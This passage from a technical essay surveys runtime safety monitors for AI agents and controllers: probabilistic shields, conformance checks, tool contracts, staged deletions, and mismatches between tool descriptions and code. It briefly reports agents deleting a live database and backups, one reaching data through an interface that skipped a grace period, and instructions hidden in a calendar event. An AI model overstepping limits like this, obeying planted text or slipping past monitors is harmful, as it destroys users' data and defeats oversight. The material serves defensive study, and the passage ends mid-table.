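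In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios at each of the three thresholds tested. It also gave false alarms on 0% of safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Wang and Sun consider 0.3 a practical choice. At that threshold, however, one warning came 0.34 seconds before a collision and another 0.01 seconds before a car broke the rule on stopping at a red light. At 0.7, those warnings came about 24 and 15 seconds ahead, but they didn't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones because the monitor warned on every safe drive too.

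### Thirty traces, and what more would buy

ProbGuard includes a theorem that sets a condition on the number of visits to each abstract state, given an error ε and a failure probability δ. If the traces meet this condition, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's.

Wang and Sun calculate how many traces are needed to keep the error within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000, but the experiments used 30 per task. For driving, they could not meet the condition, so they used plain counts without smoothing and a weaker theorem that covers only the one property the monitor checks. That theorem requires 185 to 1,016 traces, and the experiments again used 30 per scenario. They say they wanted to learn whether the monitor is useful with little data, not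 to certify it. The results in the table therefore test a working prototype whose probabilities have no statistical guarantee.

The numbers differ so much because some chains greatly magnify small errors. In the driving model, the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps and moves to another with a probability below one in 100,000. If a car has a 0.001% chance per step of moving to a safe state and the same chance of moving to a dangerous one, it will eventually reach danger half the time. If the chance of moving to the dangerous state is really 0.002%, it will reach danger two thirds of the time, so an error of 0.001 percentage points in one transition changes the final answer by 17 points.

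More traces would meet the theorem's condition but would not fix an inadequate abstraction, and Wang and Sun state that their guarantee does not cover errors caused by one. This limit matters more than the shortage of traces because the theorem compares the learned chain with a true chain on the same abstract states, and no such chain exists if a hidden variable links one step to the next. With 100,000 traces of the ten-deletion run, a builder would get a very precise estimate of 18.3%, which is wrong, and the sampling condition would not reveal the error.

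### Shields for a range of probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with estimation error inside the calculation. From the samples of each action in each state, it computes an interval for the probability of every next state. If none of 30 deletions lost a file, the interval for a loss runs from 0 to 11.6% at 95% confidence. (The upper end is above 9.5% because the method divides the permitted 5% of error between the two ends of the interval.)

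A guarantee about the whole model requires all the intervals to be right at once, so each needs a higher confidence level. A model with four states and two actions has up to 32 transitions. To be 95% confident that all their intervals are right, the method would have to widen the interval for a loss to 21.2%.

The shield then plans against an imaginary opponent who may choose any probabilities within the intervals. For each state s, it computes an upper bound β(s) on the risk. The bound is 1 if s is already a violation. Otherwise it satisfies

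β(s) = minₐ maxμ Σ μ(s′) β(s′),

where a ranges over the actions, μ over the distributions that the intervals allow for that action, and the sum over the next states s′. The shield looks for the action with the least risk when the opponent picks the worst probabilities.

Limiting the risk of each action separately would not limit the total risk of a violation. Jansen and colleagues' shield compares each action with the safest one available and assumes that the agent will choose as safely as possible afterwards. They point out that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely. The robust shield therefore keeps a budget that starts at p, the highest permitted probability of a violation. It permits a choice only if the worst-case average of the next state's budget, counting a violation as a budget of 1, is no greater than the current budget.

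Suppose p is 5%, a useful call has a worst-case failure probability of 2%, and the agent can always decline to make it. After one successful call, the remaining budget is (5% − 2%) / 0.98, or 3.1%. After a second, it is 1.1%, which is too little to make a third call with certainty. Because the shield works with probabilities of choosing actions, the agent could still make the third call with a probability of up to 54%.

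The soundness theorem states that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, any agent that complies with the shield violates the property with probability at most p. This bound holds with the same confidence as the intervals, so a typical guarantee has two numbers, for example 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%.

The theorem also places a condition on the abstraction, and more sampling cannot make up for violating it. Two concrete states may share an abstract state only if they have the same labels and available actions, and if each action gives them the same possible probabilities of reaching every abstract state. The four-state file model fails this condition because it merges states with different mirroring settings. A builder could restore soundness by setting the interval for the probability of a loss to 0 to 100% regardless of the logs, which would cover both settings.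 But the monitor would then go back to blocking every deletion of an uploaded file.

The condition does allow a builder to leave out anything that affects only task success. In one of the Pac-Man tests, the map has 28 free cells, each of which may still hold a coin, so there are up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins. Coins affect the score but not the ghost's movements, so the shield omits them and needs only 4,624 states.

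The interval for an unseen outcome never shrinks to zero, however many clean samples a builder collects. The method therefore also assumes either that the builder knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. In the second case, the builder can dismiss unseen outcomes once the lower limits on the observed outcomes' probabilities add up to more than 1 minus that minimum.

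A builder may assume that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 5%. If only one outcome appears in the logs, ruling out any others takes 72 samples, using a 95% confidence interval for that one outcome's probability. With an assumed minimum of 0.1%, it takes about 3,700. Logs cannot confirm the assumed minimum. If an upload fails silently once in 10,000 attempts, a builder who assumes a minimum of 0.1% may conclude with high confidence that it never fails.

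In simulation, a shield that used the best single estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate in number, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the method could build them. With few samples, they were overcautious and their agents earned less reward. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the rewards under the robust shields came close to those under a shield that used the true probabilities.

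Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the experiments averaged over three repetitions. Fifteen episodes without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of 18%, so one evaluation could not confirm the 95% safety level required in one of the Pac-Man tests. The theorem is stronger evidence for safety, and the experiments are more informative about how much safety reduces performance. The experiments also relied on a simulator that could supply up to 20,000 samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Ordinary agent logs contain many samples of common actions and few or none of rare ones.

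### When detectors fail together

Even perfect transition probabilities are of little use if the monitor misreads the current state. A monitor can track every state consistent with its observations, but if a detector can be wrong about any file, that set may soon include states in which every action is dangerous. The monitor can instead bound the probability that its reading is wrong.

Suppose a monitor has two ways to check that the server has a copy of a file before allowing the file to be deleted. One queries the server, and the other reads the status shown by the upload program. When there is no copy, each check wrongly reports one 10% of the time. These error rates do not determine how often both checks are wrong together.

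| How the errors are related | Both checks wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Always occur together | 10% | 10% |
| Never occur together | 0% | 20% |

A builder who assumes independence would put the risk of a false confirmation from both checks at 1%. If both checks read the same out-of-date record, the risk is 10%, and the second check does nothing to reduce it. Without knowing how the errors are related, the builder can say only that the probability of both checks being wrong is at most the smaller of their two error rates. The probability that at least one is wrong, which matters when each check guards a different file, is at most the sum of the two rates.

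*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends these limits to whole runs. In one of its examples, an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file to remove personal details. If the tool misses a detail with probability p and the two attempts are assumed to be independent, the probability of missing it both times is p². But a tool that misses a detail the first time is likely to miss it again, so the true probability may be p.

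In a longer example, an agent redacts file a, combines the result with file b, and sends the combined file to an outside company. File a contains sensitive data with probability 90%, file b with probability 20%, and the redaction fails with probability 10%. If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data from a survives redaction is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of a leak from either file is 27.2%. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when a is sensitive and b is not, so the chance of a leak is 10% + 20%, or 30%. A monitor that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would therefore permit this one if it assumed independence but block it if it assumed the worst case.

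Turning each reading into a yes or no before combining them can be worse. Suppose a detector gives one message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another a 25% chance. A cut-off of 50% clears both, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

To find the worst case for a run, the method looks for the highest risk among all joint distributions that fit the known error rates and the rules for how each tool passes sensitive data from file to file. The exact calculation needs a separate probability for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so the method keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. The computed maximum may be too high, because some of the resulting sets of numbers match no real distribution, but it cannot be too low, because every real distribution is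 still among the candidates. This is another over-approximation, of probability distributions instead of behaviours.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on sequences of shell commands and on recorded agent runs, using only cases small enough to solve exactly. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. They generated the detectors' error rates at random and counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above a limit. In one comparison on the shell commands, with a 50% limit, the new method blocked all of the unsafe actions, while a method that assumed independence blocked 83%. The 17% it missed were actions whose worst-case risk it underestimated, and they would not necessarily have leaked data.

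Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When sensitive data tends to occur in all the files or in none, the chance that at least one file contains it is lower than independence implies. In a test with such files and a limit of 20%, only 61% of the actions that the independence method blocked needed blocking, compared with 98% for the new method, which accounted for the correlation.

The same reasoning applies to the ten deletions. If each has a 2% chance of destroying a file, the risk of losing at least one file is at most 20%, however the deletions are related. The true risk across all runs (2%) and the Markov model's estimate (18.3%) both fall within that limit. The limit does not apply to the user who always mirrors, because that user's risk per deletion is not 2%.

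A bound that avoids assumptions can become too high to be useful in long runs. A hundred files with a 1% risk each give a worst-case total of 100%, and the monitor would then block everything. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can drift towards 100% and that someone has to write the rules for each tool beforehand, which is hardly possible when an agent writes its own scripts. They also assume that attackers cannot influence how often the detectors fail. If an attacker finds a way of phrasing confidential data that a detector always misses, that detector's error rate rises from, say, 10% to 100%, and the computed bound no longer applies.

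## Checking at run time that the real system still fits the model

Calculations on a model can't show that it matches the real system, but observing the system can reveal a mismatch. A *conformance check* tests whether the model allows the change a monitor observes between the start and end of a step. If the four-state file model predicts (0, 1) after a deletion and the monitor finds (0, 0), the model is wrong, and any proof based on it may not hold on this laptop.

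### Carrying a proof over to a single run

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) combines such checks with a safety proof. It deals with computer-controlled machines, whose models contain both a program's choices and the differential equations of the physical process. The proof, done offline, shows that every run of the model from a permitted starting state is safe. A theorem prover then derives a formula C(s, s′) that is true only if the model can go from state s to state s′. While the machine runs, the monitor evaluates this formula on each pair of successive observations.

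Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the observed states. If s₀ is a permitted starting state and C is true of every successive pair, then sₙ is safe. This follows because each successful check means the model has a run from one observed state to the next. These runs join end to end to form a single run of the model from s₀ to sₙ, and the offline proof covers all such runs.

ModelPlex needs no description of the real tools because it tests only the steps the real system takes, whereas a simulation relation covers every step the system could take. ModelPlex's guarantee therefore extends only to the latest observed state. Later states are also safe if later steps fit the model, but a successful check does not show that those steps will fit. For example, on a laptop with mirroring on, the upload from (1, 0) to (1, 1) fits the four-state model, but the next deletion destroys the file.

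Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a tank with a maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. Marking the later observation with a prime and writing t′ for the time since the controller's choice, the derived formula requires that

- −1 ≤ f′ ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next choice,
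- x′ = x + f′t′, so the level changed by exactly the amount that flowed in or out,
- x ≥ 0, x′ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t′ ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank's maximum is 10 litres, the level is 8 and the controller chooses an inflow of 0.5 litres per second for two seconds. The model predicts 9 litres. A reading of 9.3 is within the safe range, but it fails the check because the model does not account for the extra 0.3 litres. A monitor that checked only for an overflow would react too late to prevent one.

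The theorem prover obtains the formula by trying to prove that the model can get from s to s′ for arbitrary values. This is not true in general, so some conditions remain unproved, and these become the formula. The prover does this work before the machine starts, so the monitor only has to evaluate an arithmetic formula at run time. For a ground robot, the prover took 23 seconds to derive a check on the controller's choices, which uses 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the controller's executable code, so that safety depends only on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled.

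No real tank satisfies x′ = x + f′t′ exactly, so a builder has to add tolerances for sensor error, clock drift and uneven flow to the model and prove safety again. Wider tolerances cause fewer false alarms but require the controller to leave a larger margin. For instance, if the sensor can be wrong by u litres, the controller has to act as if the level were u litres higher than the reading.

### When the check fails

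Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank whose controller runs every two seconds. At t = 4 the controller chose an unsafe inflow. A separate check on the controller's choices rejected the command before it reached the valves, and a fail-safe action drained the tank instead. Between t = 12 and t = 14 an unexplained extra inflow raised the level. The controller's choices were all permissible, so only the check on the whole model could detect the extra inflow, which it did at t = 14. The fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing, but only because the disturbance was small.

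Whether the monitor can still guarantee safety depends on which of the two failures it detects. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a theorem for each. If the monitor rejects a command that has not yet taken effect, replacing it with a verified fallback keeps the system safe. If the monitor instead observes a physical effect that the model does not allow, the theorem guarantees safety only for a fallback that starts from the state before the bad step, and the system has already left that state.

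ModelPlex can add a prediction check so that it acts early enough. Before a command takes effect, this check tests whether the system would stay safe until the next control cycle even if it deviated from the model by up to a stated limit. No guarantee is possible without such a limit, because an arbitrarily large deviation could make the system unsafe between two observations.

The ground robot shows how much depends on the limit. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove that a robot never collides with anything while it is moving, provided that obstacles move no faster than an assumed speed V. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

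v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where v is its speed, A its maximum acceleration, b its braking power and ε the longest time between decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, the next is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes, and the last covers one more control cycle before braking begins. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with V = 1 m/s, A and b equal to 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, the required distance is 1.7 metres.

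The run-time monitor checks that the measured speed of obstacles does not exceed V and that each decision is one the model permits: braking, staying stopped, or accelerating with enough room. If a check fails, the robot brakes to a stop. Suppose a person 1.7 metres away walks straight towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, slightly faster than assumed, and the robot brakes at once. It stops after half a metre, with the person about 10 centimetres away. If the person runs at 2 m/s instead, they collide after about 0.6 seconds, while the robot is still moving. The monitor detects both violations, but braking stops the robot before contact only when the person is walking.

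Any deviation is serious when the agent deletes a file, because if the check after delete finds (0, 0), the file is already gone and the monitor can't restore it. Checking can still limit further damage. In the earlier example of ten deletions on a laptop with mirroring on, a monitor that checks the server after each deletion stops the agent after one lost file instead of ten. This assumes that mirroring deletes the remote copy before the check. If the remote copy disappears a minute later, the agent may delete several files before the monitor detects the loss.

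A conformance check is much more useful when the first deviation is harmless. In Gemini CLI's missing-folder case, a check after the first command would have detected the missing folder before any file moved. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database and its backups in a single call, so a check afterwards could only have detected the loss.

### Uncertain readings and slow drift

The theorem behind ModelPlex requires the monitor to observe every variable that appears in the model, the property or the formula. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer relax this requirement for sensors that may be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. The monitor checks whether *some* true values within Δ of the two readings fit the model. The true values are unknown, so the controller has to choose actions that are safe for *all* values within Δ of the readings.

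Checking one pair of readings at a time can miss a slow change. Suppose an agent has permission only to read files on a server, so the number of files should stay constant. The server's count can be wrong by up to five, and the monitor gets three readings.

| Reading | Possible true number | Consistent with the previous reading alone | Consistent with all readings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95–105 | – | 95–105 |
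| 92 | 87–97 | yes, if the number is 95–97 | 95–97 |
| 84 | 79–89 | yes, if the number is 87–89 | none |

Sensor error could explain each consecutive pair of readings, but no constant value fits all three. In general, the true value can drift by as much as 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps without failing a pairwise check. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which the model assumes is constant. The speed begins to drift at the sixth time step, but the pairwise check fails only at the eighth, when a single change is too large for sensor error to explain. They solve this by carrying forward the range of values that fit all the readings so far, as in the last column of the table, which requires storing only two numbers.

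Both versions assume that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ. If the monitor relies on the report of an upload tool that can fail silently, the check succeeds even when the server has no copy, so here too the monitor needs an independent reading.

### Keeping several models until observation rules them out

A monitor that stops whenever its only model fails may stop often. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models instead. Each has a safety proof, a check on actions, and a check on observed steps. The agent may take an action only if every remaining candidate permits it. When an observed step does not fit a candidate, the method discards that candidate, which may allow the agent more actions.

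If one candidate is accurate, its check on observed steps never fails, so it stays in the set. Every action the agent takes is then safe according to that candidate, so the agent is safe even without knowing which candidate is accurate. In the file example, one candidate has mirroring off and the other has it on. Both permit uploading, but only the first permits deleting an uploaded file. Uploading has the same visible result in both, so no number of uploads would show which is accurate. Fulton and Platzer describe a version of the method in which the agent favours actions likely to eliminate candidates. In this example, the agent would run the scrap-file test described earlier.

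Candidate models can differ in more than the value of a hidden variable. Fulton and Platzer generate them at design time by changing a model's differential equations, control program and safety proof together, to anticipate ways reality might differ from the original model. Similarly, for a storage service, a builder could write one candidate in which deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days and another in which deletion is final.

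The method fails if no candidate is accurate. Suppose the server silently deletes any file that has had no local copy for a week. Neither mirroring model includes this, but the candidate with mirroring off fits all the monitor's observations until the first file disappears. A discarded candidate can also become accurate later, if a user turns mirroring on after the scrap-file test. The method also always needs an action that every remaining candidate permits. A file agent can usually stop, but a machine in motion may have no action that is safe under two very different models.

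### Combining confidence in separate assumptions

A yes-or-no check is hard to apply to an assumption that the monitor can observe only indirectly, such as that a vehicle's steering has no fault. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that such an assumption holds. They prove a system safe under explicit assumptions, build a separate monitor for each assumption, and then combine the monitors' outputs into a single estimate of how likely it is that the proof applies.

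The simplest way to combine a monitor's confidence levels for two assumptions is to multiply them. If its confidence is 90% that mirroring is off and 95% that the server has the file, its confidence that both are true is 85.5%. As with the two checks on the server in the previous section, this is right only if the two assumptions fail independently.

A monitor is *calibrated* if, among the moments when it outputs 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues' main theorem limits the average gap between the combined confidence and the true chance of safety to e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where

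- e₁ is the highest chance that a real run is safe although the model does not contain it,
- e₂ is the highest chance that a run of the model is safe although it violates the assumptions,
- e₃ is the average calibration error of the combined confidence as a prediction of the assumptions.

The terms e₁ and e₂ are there because the proof doesn't cover runs outside the model and its assumptions. If many of those runs are safe anyway, low confidence in the assumptions predicts danger poorly. A second theorem needs only that the confidence never overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by more than e. It then never overstates the chance of safety by more than e either, because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. This result matters more for a monitor that approves actions, because overconfidence is the error that leads it to approve harmful ones.

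Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One is an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The other is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, despite a 33% chance that a fin gets stuck. In each, a *state monitor* estimates whether the position and similar quantities are in the range the proof covers, and a *dynamics monitor* tests whether recent readings fit the equations of motion. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle.

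The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety. Errors are in percentage points. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence | Car: average error | Car: worst overconfidence | Car: ranking | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: worst overconfidence | Vehicle: ranking |
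|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 29 | 46 | 0.70 | 11 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Dynamics monitor alone | 24 | 44 | 0.67 | 24 | 32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 13 | 18 | 0.78 | 11 | 18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 22 | 47 | 0.74 | 19 | 42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 13 | −2 | 0.76 | 8 | 14 | 0.83 |

The product predicted safety at least as well as either monitor alone on every measure. The weighted average was badly overconfident because high confidence in one assumption can offset low confidence in the other, even though the proof needs both to hold. Logistic regression, a standard method that learns the best weights, did well on both systems but needs recordings of both monitors running at the same time.

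When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time. For the car, the product's average error as a prediction of whether the assumptions held was about 9 points. Adding the 18% gives a limit of roughly 27 points for its error as a prediction of safety. The measured error was 13 points, well below that limit.

An overconfidence of 18 points is still too much for a monitor that has to approve irreversible actions. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to reduce it by penalising overconfidence more heavily when they calibrated the individual monitors. For the vehicle, this made the product underconfident throughout but raised its average error from 11 to 31 points. For the car, it barely helped, because the dynamics monitor became *less* conservative when it was already more than 90% confident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences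 as an early warning and making the final safety decision in some other way.

### Contracts on tool calls

A language agent's tools don't come with differential equations, but a builder can attach a *contract* to each one. A contract states an assumption about the situation before a call and a guarantee about the situation afterwards. A conformance check compares the guarantee, which is the predicted effect, with the observed change. If the assumption was true and the guarantee fails, the tool does not behave as the contract describes, a problem covered in the next section. If the assumption was false, the monitor should have blocked the call.

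Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that safety depends on three sets of information that become available at different times, which determines when a monitor can check each part of a contract. A monitor can compare a plan with the user's wishes and the applicable rules before it observes anything. It needs fresh readings to judge whether the plan suits the current situation, and it has to watch the execution to judge how well it is going. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The plan obeys every rule, but one room is closed for a clinical procedure, which the monitor could not have learned from the instructions.

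The same division applies to deleting an uploaded file.

| Time of the check | What the contract requires | What a failed check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | The user wants the local copy gone and the remote copy kept | The whole plan |
| After reading the current state | The server has an identical copy, and mirroring is off | The deletion |
| After the call | The local copy is gone, the remote copy remains, and no other monitored file has changed | Later calls |

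Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single layer of protection can be enough. They would count a single program that ran all three checks as containing three layers, so their argument is about when checks run, not how many components run them. The argument rules out a guardrail that reads only the agent's text. They cite Agent-C, a system that forces an agent's calls to follow ordering rules and that reached perfect compliance on simulated retail and airline tasks. But an agent can obey the rule "upload before you delete" and still lose the file on a laptop with mirroring on, because the rule constrains the order of the calls and not their effects.

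In their architecture, each layer's guarantee holds with some probability and serves as the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. If a builder knows only the three separate probabilities, the worst case is again that the failures never coincide, so their probabilities add up. Three layers at 99% therefore give at least 97%, while three layers at 60% give no assurance. Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems estimating these probabilities from runs that are not independent and keeping them valid as the deployed system changes. They also report that another system, Agent Behavioral Contracts, detected 5.2 to 6.8 "soft violations" per session that agents without contracts missed. This is evidence that contracts detect deviations, but not that they do so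 before harm occurs.

The last requirement in the table, that nothing else has changed, is the hardest to check. ModelPlex can include this condition for any variable the monitor measures. On an ordinary computer, though, the user and other programs change files all the time, so a monitor that treated every change as a violation would raise constant alarms. A monitor that watched only the files named in the call would miss damage elsewhere, such as the loss of PocketOS's backups. A builder has to choose in advance what to watch, and the most valuable things to watch are those the user could not replace.

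### Dry runs and reversible steps

Some tools offer a *dry run*, which lists what a call would do without doing it, so part of the check can happen before the call. The tool's own code then serves as the model, which avoids many errors that a hand-written model would contain. When Claude Code was about to delete a test folder with links into a live project, a listing that followed those links would have shown about 48,000 files, far more than a test folder should hold. But a dry run covers only the tool that performs it. A dry run of delete would list the local copy but not the remote one, which a separate mirroring program removes. The situation can also change between the dry run and the real call.

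Staging goes further by making the real call reversible until the monitor has checked its effects. In a database transaction, for example, a program can make changes, inspect the result and then commit or cancel them. In the terms of Mitsch and Platzer's theorems, staging turns an effect that the monitor discovers too late into a command it can still withdraw. They note that pure software can sometimes be suspended when it violates a property, while a car cannot go back in time. An agent that uses outside services is often more like the car, because it cannot recall an email or a payment.

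A monitor can stage the file deletion by first having the file moved to a holding folder that mirroring does not cover. Let H be 1 if the file is in the holding folder and 0 otherwise. Suppose that mirroring treats moving a file out of its folder as a deletion.

| Step | (L, R, H) with mirroring off | (L, R, H) with mirroring on |
|---|---|---|
| After the upload | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Move the local copy to the holding folder | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
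| Wait, then query the server | Remote copy present | Remote copy missing |
| Finish or undo | Empty the holding folder: (0, 1, 0) | Move the file back: (1, 0, 0) |

At least one copy survives in every state, and the monitor never has to be given the mirroring setting. The experiment shows what the setting is while a spare copy still exists. The final step is irreversible, but by then the mirrored folder holds no local copy, so the setting no longer affects the remote copy.

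The drawback is that the disk space stays in use during the wait, which has to be longer than mirroring ever takes. If the laptop is offline, no fixed wait is long enough, so the monitor should empty the folder only after the mirroring program has finished synchronising. The holding folder must also be protected from other programs. If a clean-up tool can empty it, as in the earlier example of the trash, H can fall to 0 at any time, and the model has to include that transition.

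The monitor must also block every way round the staged tool, such as the interface without a grace period that PocketOS's agent used.

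## Whether tools do what the monitor's model says they do

For a tool-using agent, much of the monitor's model is a list of contracts, one per tool, that state what changes a call can make. Each contract is only as accurate as its author's knowledge of the tool. The file example needs only two contracts, for upload and delete, and one person could write both the tools and the contracts. But a working agent may have dozens of tools from several companies, and whoever builds its monitor usually has to rely on the developers' descriptions of them.

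### The hints that tools carry

Many of these descriptions reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server. The program that runs the agent, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a definition of the arguments and, usually, a plain-language description. The language model picks tools using this information, without access to their code.

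A server can also attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines each hint and gives the value a client should assume if it is missing.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
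| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool can deal with unpredictable outside parties, such as websites | True |

The assumed values are the worst case for each hint, so together they work like an over-approximation. Without other information, a client has to allow for a tool changing things, destroying things and reaching the outside world. Any hint that differs from its assumed value removes behaviour from the monitor's model. If that hint is wrong, the model omits something the tool can do, which makes a "safe" verdict unreliable.

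The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat hints about a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the protocol's official blog (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the design how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. The designers compromised by calling every such flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted. Many servers supply no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they then assume the worst about a tool.

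Accurate hints are also too coarse for the file example. A truthful developer would mark the delete tool as destructive, but the hint doesn't indicate which data the tool can destroy. A monitor with no other information would have to assume that deleting the local copy can remove the remote one too, so it would again flag every deletion of an uploaded file.

Some dangers arise only from combinations of tools. Researchers have shown that an attacker can hide instructions in a calendar event, which an agent reads with one tool and carries out with another that runs code. The attack becomes possible when an agent can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out, even if every tool works exactly as described. A monitor that follows whole runs can catch this, but its model needs variables that record whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted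 text. The four hints don't supply all of this information. In March 2026, five proposals for additional annotations or related features were open, some of which would help supply what is missing.

A description can also go out of date during a run, because a server may change its list of tools while the agent is working. Stored data can also change without a tool call. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the agent a reference to pass back later. The specification advises developers to state in the tool's description how long the stored data lasts. If a basket expires after 24 hours, the monitor's model should include that transition, but the builder may find it only in the text of the description.

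### Comparing descriptions with code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often tool descriptions differ from the code behind them. It covers names, argument definitions and plain-language descriptions, but not the four hints.

Ψ_claim is the set of effects that a tool's description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set of effects that its code produces. A tool has an *undeclared side effect* if Ψ_act contains an effect that is not in Ψ_claim. A description can list side effects that never happen and still count as consistent, so the definition applies over-approximation to a single tool. The description of a tool's main function, however, must match the code exactly, so a description that claims more than the code does also counts as inconsistent.

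Undeclared side effects include heavy use of resources, lasting changes to the system and disclosure of sensitive data. One tool in the study saves generated code to a file, as described, but also changes the file's permissions. Another is described as converting a "local" PDF but uploads the file to an outside service. A third, described as a simple echo, adds a secret key to the message it returns.

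The sample came from an earlier study that had gathered servers from several online marketplaces. Shi and colleagues kept those written in Python, the most common language, which accounts for nearly 40% of working servers. These 2,214 servers had 19,200 tools, but 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check.

DCIChecker checks tools without running them. It collects the code of each tool and of the functions it calls within the same project, up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the code with the tool's description twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If its two answers conflict, the model is prompted a third time to weigh the reasons given for each.

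The wording of the question greatly affects the results. On 400 real, hand-labelled tools, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full method found 97.5%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

The 97.5% figure is probably too high for tools in general, because DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools but only 11% of the tools it checked overall. Among the 200 tools it had passed, people found five (2.5%) that were inconsistent. If the same rate applies to all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly identified about 1,830, or roughly 83% of the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses.

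DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common main fault, in 35.4% of the flagged tools, was that the description included something the code doesn't do. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of all tools with descriptions. At that rate, ten tools picked at random would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one with this fault. The true rate may be higher, because each tool counted only under its main fault. But the figures give equal weight to every published tool, however rarely anyone uses it.

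The faults also cluster by server. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools accounted for 60% of the cases, so a builder who finds one bad description has reason to check the server's other tools. General security scanners miss most of these faults. Of the 197 tools that people had confirmed as inconsistent, Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21.

In the running example, the file would have been lost even if the tool's description had matched its code perfectly. A tool described as "deletes a local file", whose code does nothing else, is consistent by this definition. But a separate mirroring program removes the remote copy, and inspecting the delete tool's code would not reveal that.

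### What an undeclared effect does to the proof

Suppose a builder models a tool's transitions from the tool's description. If a real call takes the system from s to s′, but the model has no transition for that call from α(s) to α(s′), the simulation relation fails. The safety proof then no longer covers that call's result or anything after it.

The damage may appear only several calls later. Suppose a monitor's model includes the mirroring setting m and permits deleting an uploaded file when m = 0. The agent also has a tool called "show sync status" that is marked read-only but turns mirroring on as an undeclared side effect.

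| Call | Real state (L, R, m) | State that the monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Show sync status | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Delete | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

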